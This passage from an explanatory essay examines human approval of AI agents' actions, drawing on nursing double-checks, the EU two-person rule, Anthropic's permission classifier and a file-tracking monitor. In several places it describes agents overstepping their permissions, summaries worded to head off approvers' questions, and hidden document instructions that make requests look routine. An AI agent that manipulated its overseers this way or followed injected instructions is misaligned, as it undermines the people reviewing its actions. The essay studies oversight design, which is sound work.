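An agent that describes its own work may prime the approver, as a nurse does when she announces the dose before a colleague checks it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, gives the example of an agent that reports, "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version". The approver can't tell from that sentence alone whether it is an honest account or wording that heads off questions. Lumbroso wants agents to give reasons that someone can check, for instance that the older version still used a part of the system that no longer exists.

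None of these studies tested whether people miss more harmful actions when they read the agent's summary first. That seems likely, because wrong AI advice makes clinicians less accurate. Lumbroso also cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

The closest evidence on agents' actions comes from software. Anthropic's classifier did worse at catching overstepping when it could read the agent's messages and the output of its tools, so Anthropic now shows it only the user's messages and the action being judged. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the decision. Either could be the reason, and people might not respond as the software did. A simple trial could show half the approvers the summary at the start and the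 other half only after they record their own decision.

### Adding a second approver

If the agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and one approver stops 60% of the harmful ones, eight get through. If a second approver is equally good and misses harmful actions independently of the first, about three will get past both. If the second approver finds only about a third of what the first one missed, as the nurses did in the 2026 trial, about five will.

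| Arrangement | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|
| One approver | 8.0 |
| Second approver finds a third of the misses | 5.3 |
| The same, but the first approver's detection rate drops from 60% to 54% | 6.1 |
| Second approver misses independently | 3.2 |

The third row assumes social loafing about as large as that seen in the nurses. The first approver's detection rate would have to fall to 40% to cancel the benefit of adding a second approver.

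A second approver would still need about 4.4 hours to review all 988 actions that the first one approved, at 16 seconds each. Stopping each extra harmful action would take about 55 minutes if the two approvers' misses are independent, and about 100 minutes if the second catches a third of the harmful actions the first missed. That is a good use of time if the action would have wiped a company's database, but not if it would have misnamed a file.

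Giving one approver better evidence may stop more harmful actions than adding a second approver. At the rates Hossain and colleagues measured, a person who saw only the short description would let 11 of the 20 harmful actions through. If a second approver caught a third of those, about seven would still get through. With the rearranged evidence, the first approver alone would let about five through. This would take 33 seconds per action, about the same total time as two people spending 16 seconds each. These rates may not apply to ordinary work, where harmful requests are much rarer than in the experiment and approvers have less reason to be suspicious.

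None of these studies tested a second human approver, so the prediction that a second approver adds little after seeing the first approval is unconfirmed. It may be too pessimistic, because in Cymek's letter-search experiment, pairs clearly beat individuals even when the second person could see the first person's marks. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that such an approver adds less than an independent one.

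Anthropic's experiment shows how much people might add to an automated check. The classifier let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands the classifier blocked. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people as well, which is the pattern ISMP would expect from exogenous errors. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few difficult ones could account for much of the difference.

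### The European two-person rule

The EU's AI Act requires two people to check an AI system's output when it is used for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera with a database. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An annotated version of the provision, also titled *Article 14*, includes an exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

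The rule is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed it. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

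The word "separately" suggests an independent double-check, but the paragraph doesn't require that the second person be unaware of the first one's conclusion. Even if the two work apart, both start from the match that the software proposed. If two people look alike, the software and both checkers could mistake one for the other. In Skitka's flight experiment, pairs who relied on the same computer followed its wrong advice about as often as individuals did. An organization could make the check more independent by showing each person several similar faces and asking which one matches, if any, without revealing the software's choice.

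The two-person rule doesn't apply to an agent's commands, payments or messages. For high-risk systems in general, the article requires that people be able to override the output and stop the system.

### How agents differ from wards and cockpits

Sign-off is harder than checking a syringe for several reasons, one of which is volume. Anthropic says developers answering the permission prompts have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often while concentrating on something else. A nurse who had to check a colleague's work that often would have little time left for patients.

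Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's plans, tool choices and intermediate results arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The approver may also be unable to find answers to some simple questions, such as why the agent changed its plan, whereas a nurse can ask a colleague why she chose a dose.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that approvers will lose the skills they need. They draw on a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at taking over. Airline pilots have the same problem, but they train for emergencies in simulators, while most people who approve an agent's actions have no equivalent training.

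People who approve AI actions may also face attackers, unlike staff who check drugs on a ward. Someone who hides instructions in a document can try to make the agent's next request look routine.

Other differences make sign-off easier to measure and repair. Software can log every proposal and decision, so a company can count the actions people approved. The Glasgow hospital had no such count of its correct doses. A company can't tell from the logs alone which approvals were mistakes, and random audits find them slowly. If eight of 988 approved actions were harmful, an auditor who examined 100 at random would find fewer than one harmful action on average.

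Planted test cases would work better. They are also safer here than in a hospital, because a company can change just the words on the screen, as Anthropic did. To estimate a detection rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points, a company would need roughly 92 planted commands. If it hid one in every 100 prompts and each person answered 100 prompts a day, a team of 20 would see that many in a week. Measuring one person's rate that precisely would take more than four months.

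Software also makes independence easy to enforce. A system can hide one approver's decision until another has answered, without relying on anyone to keep quiet.

People can undo some of an agent's actions. Claude Code edits files inside a project without running the classifier, partly because developers keep earlier versions and can review the changes. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. A payment or a message is harder to take back, and nobody can make a leaked password secret again.

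### Which actions should a person approve?

None of these researchers argues that people should approve everything an agent does. The best evidence for requiring approval of everything is Yan's experiment, in which approving every action stopped more overreach than setting rules did. But nobody in that experiment answered more than 18 requests. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions, and did worse after 50 prompts.

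Anthropic favors an automated check for most work but recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the production systems that a company's customers depend on. This resembles ISMP's policy of reserving double-checks for the riskiest drugs. The classifier clearly beat the testers in Anthropic's experiment, but that doesn't show people will do well on the high-stakes actions left to them. Users who see fewer prompts may take each one more seriously, or they may assume the software has already caught anything dangerous.

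Automated checks can also block harmless actions. In an early test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would block about four of the 980 harmless actions in the example of 1,000.

Hossain and colleagues propose letting software block clear violations and send people the cases it can't decide. They built a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to make other files, and tested it on two small AI models. With the monitor, the number of attacks in which the models carried out forbidden actions fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell slightly, from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106 out of 120. But the monitor needs a full record of what the agent did. When parts of the record were missing and the system blocked every uncertain case,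 the models completed only 77% of legitimate tasks.

Yan thinks rules can help if they settle decisions in advance. In the experiment, a "never" rule for private information would have stopped two overreaching actions without blocking anything the user needed, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Yan suggests the system could propose narrower rules based on what people repeatedly approve, such as allowing messages to a particular recipient.

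Mitchell and colleagues would keep people involved but redesign the job to suit them. They want developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help a distracted user catch up with what the agent has been doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognize fatigue, and give them ways to keep their skills. These proposals are based mainly on research into older kinds of automation, so their effect on sign-off is still unknown.
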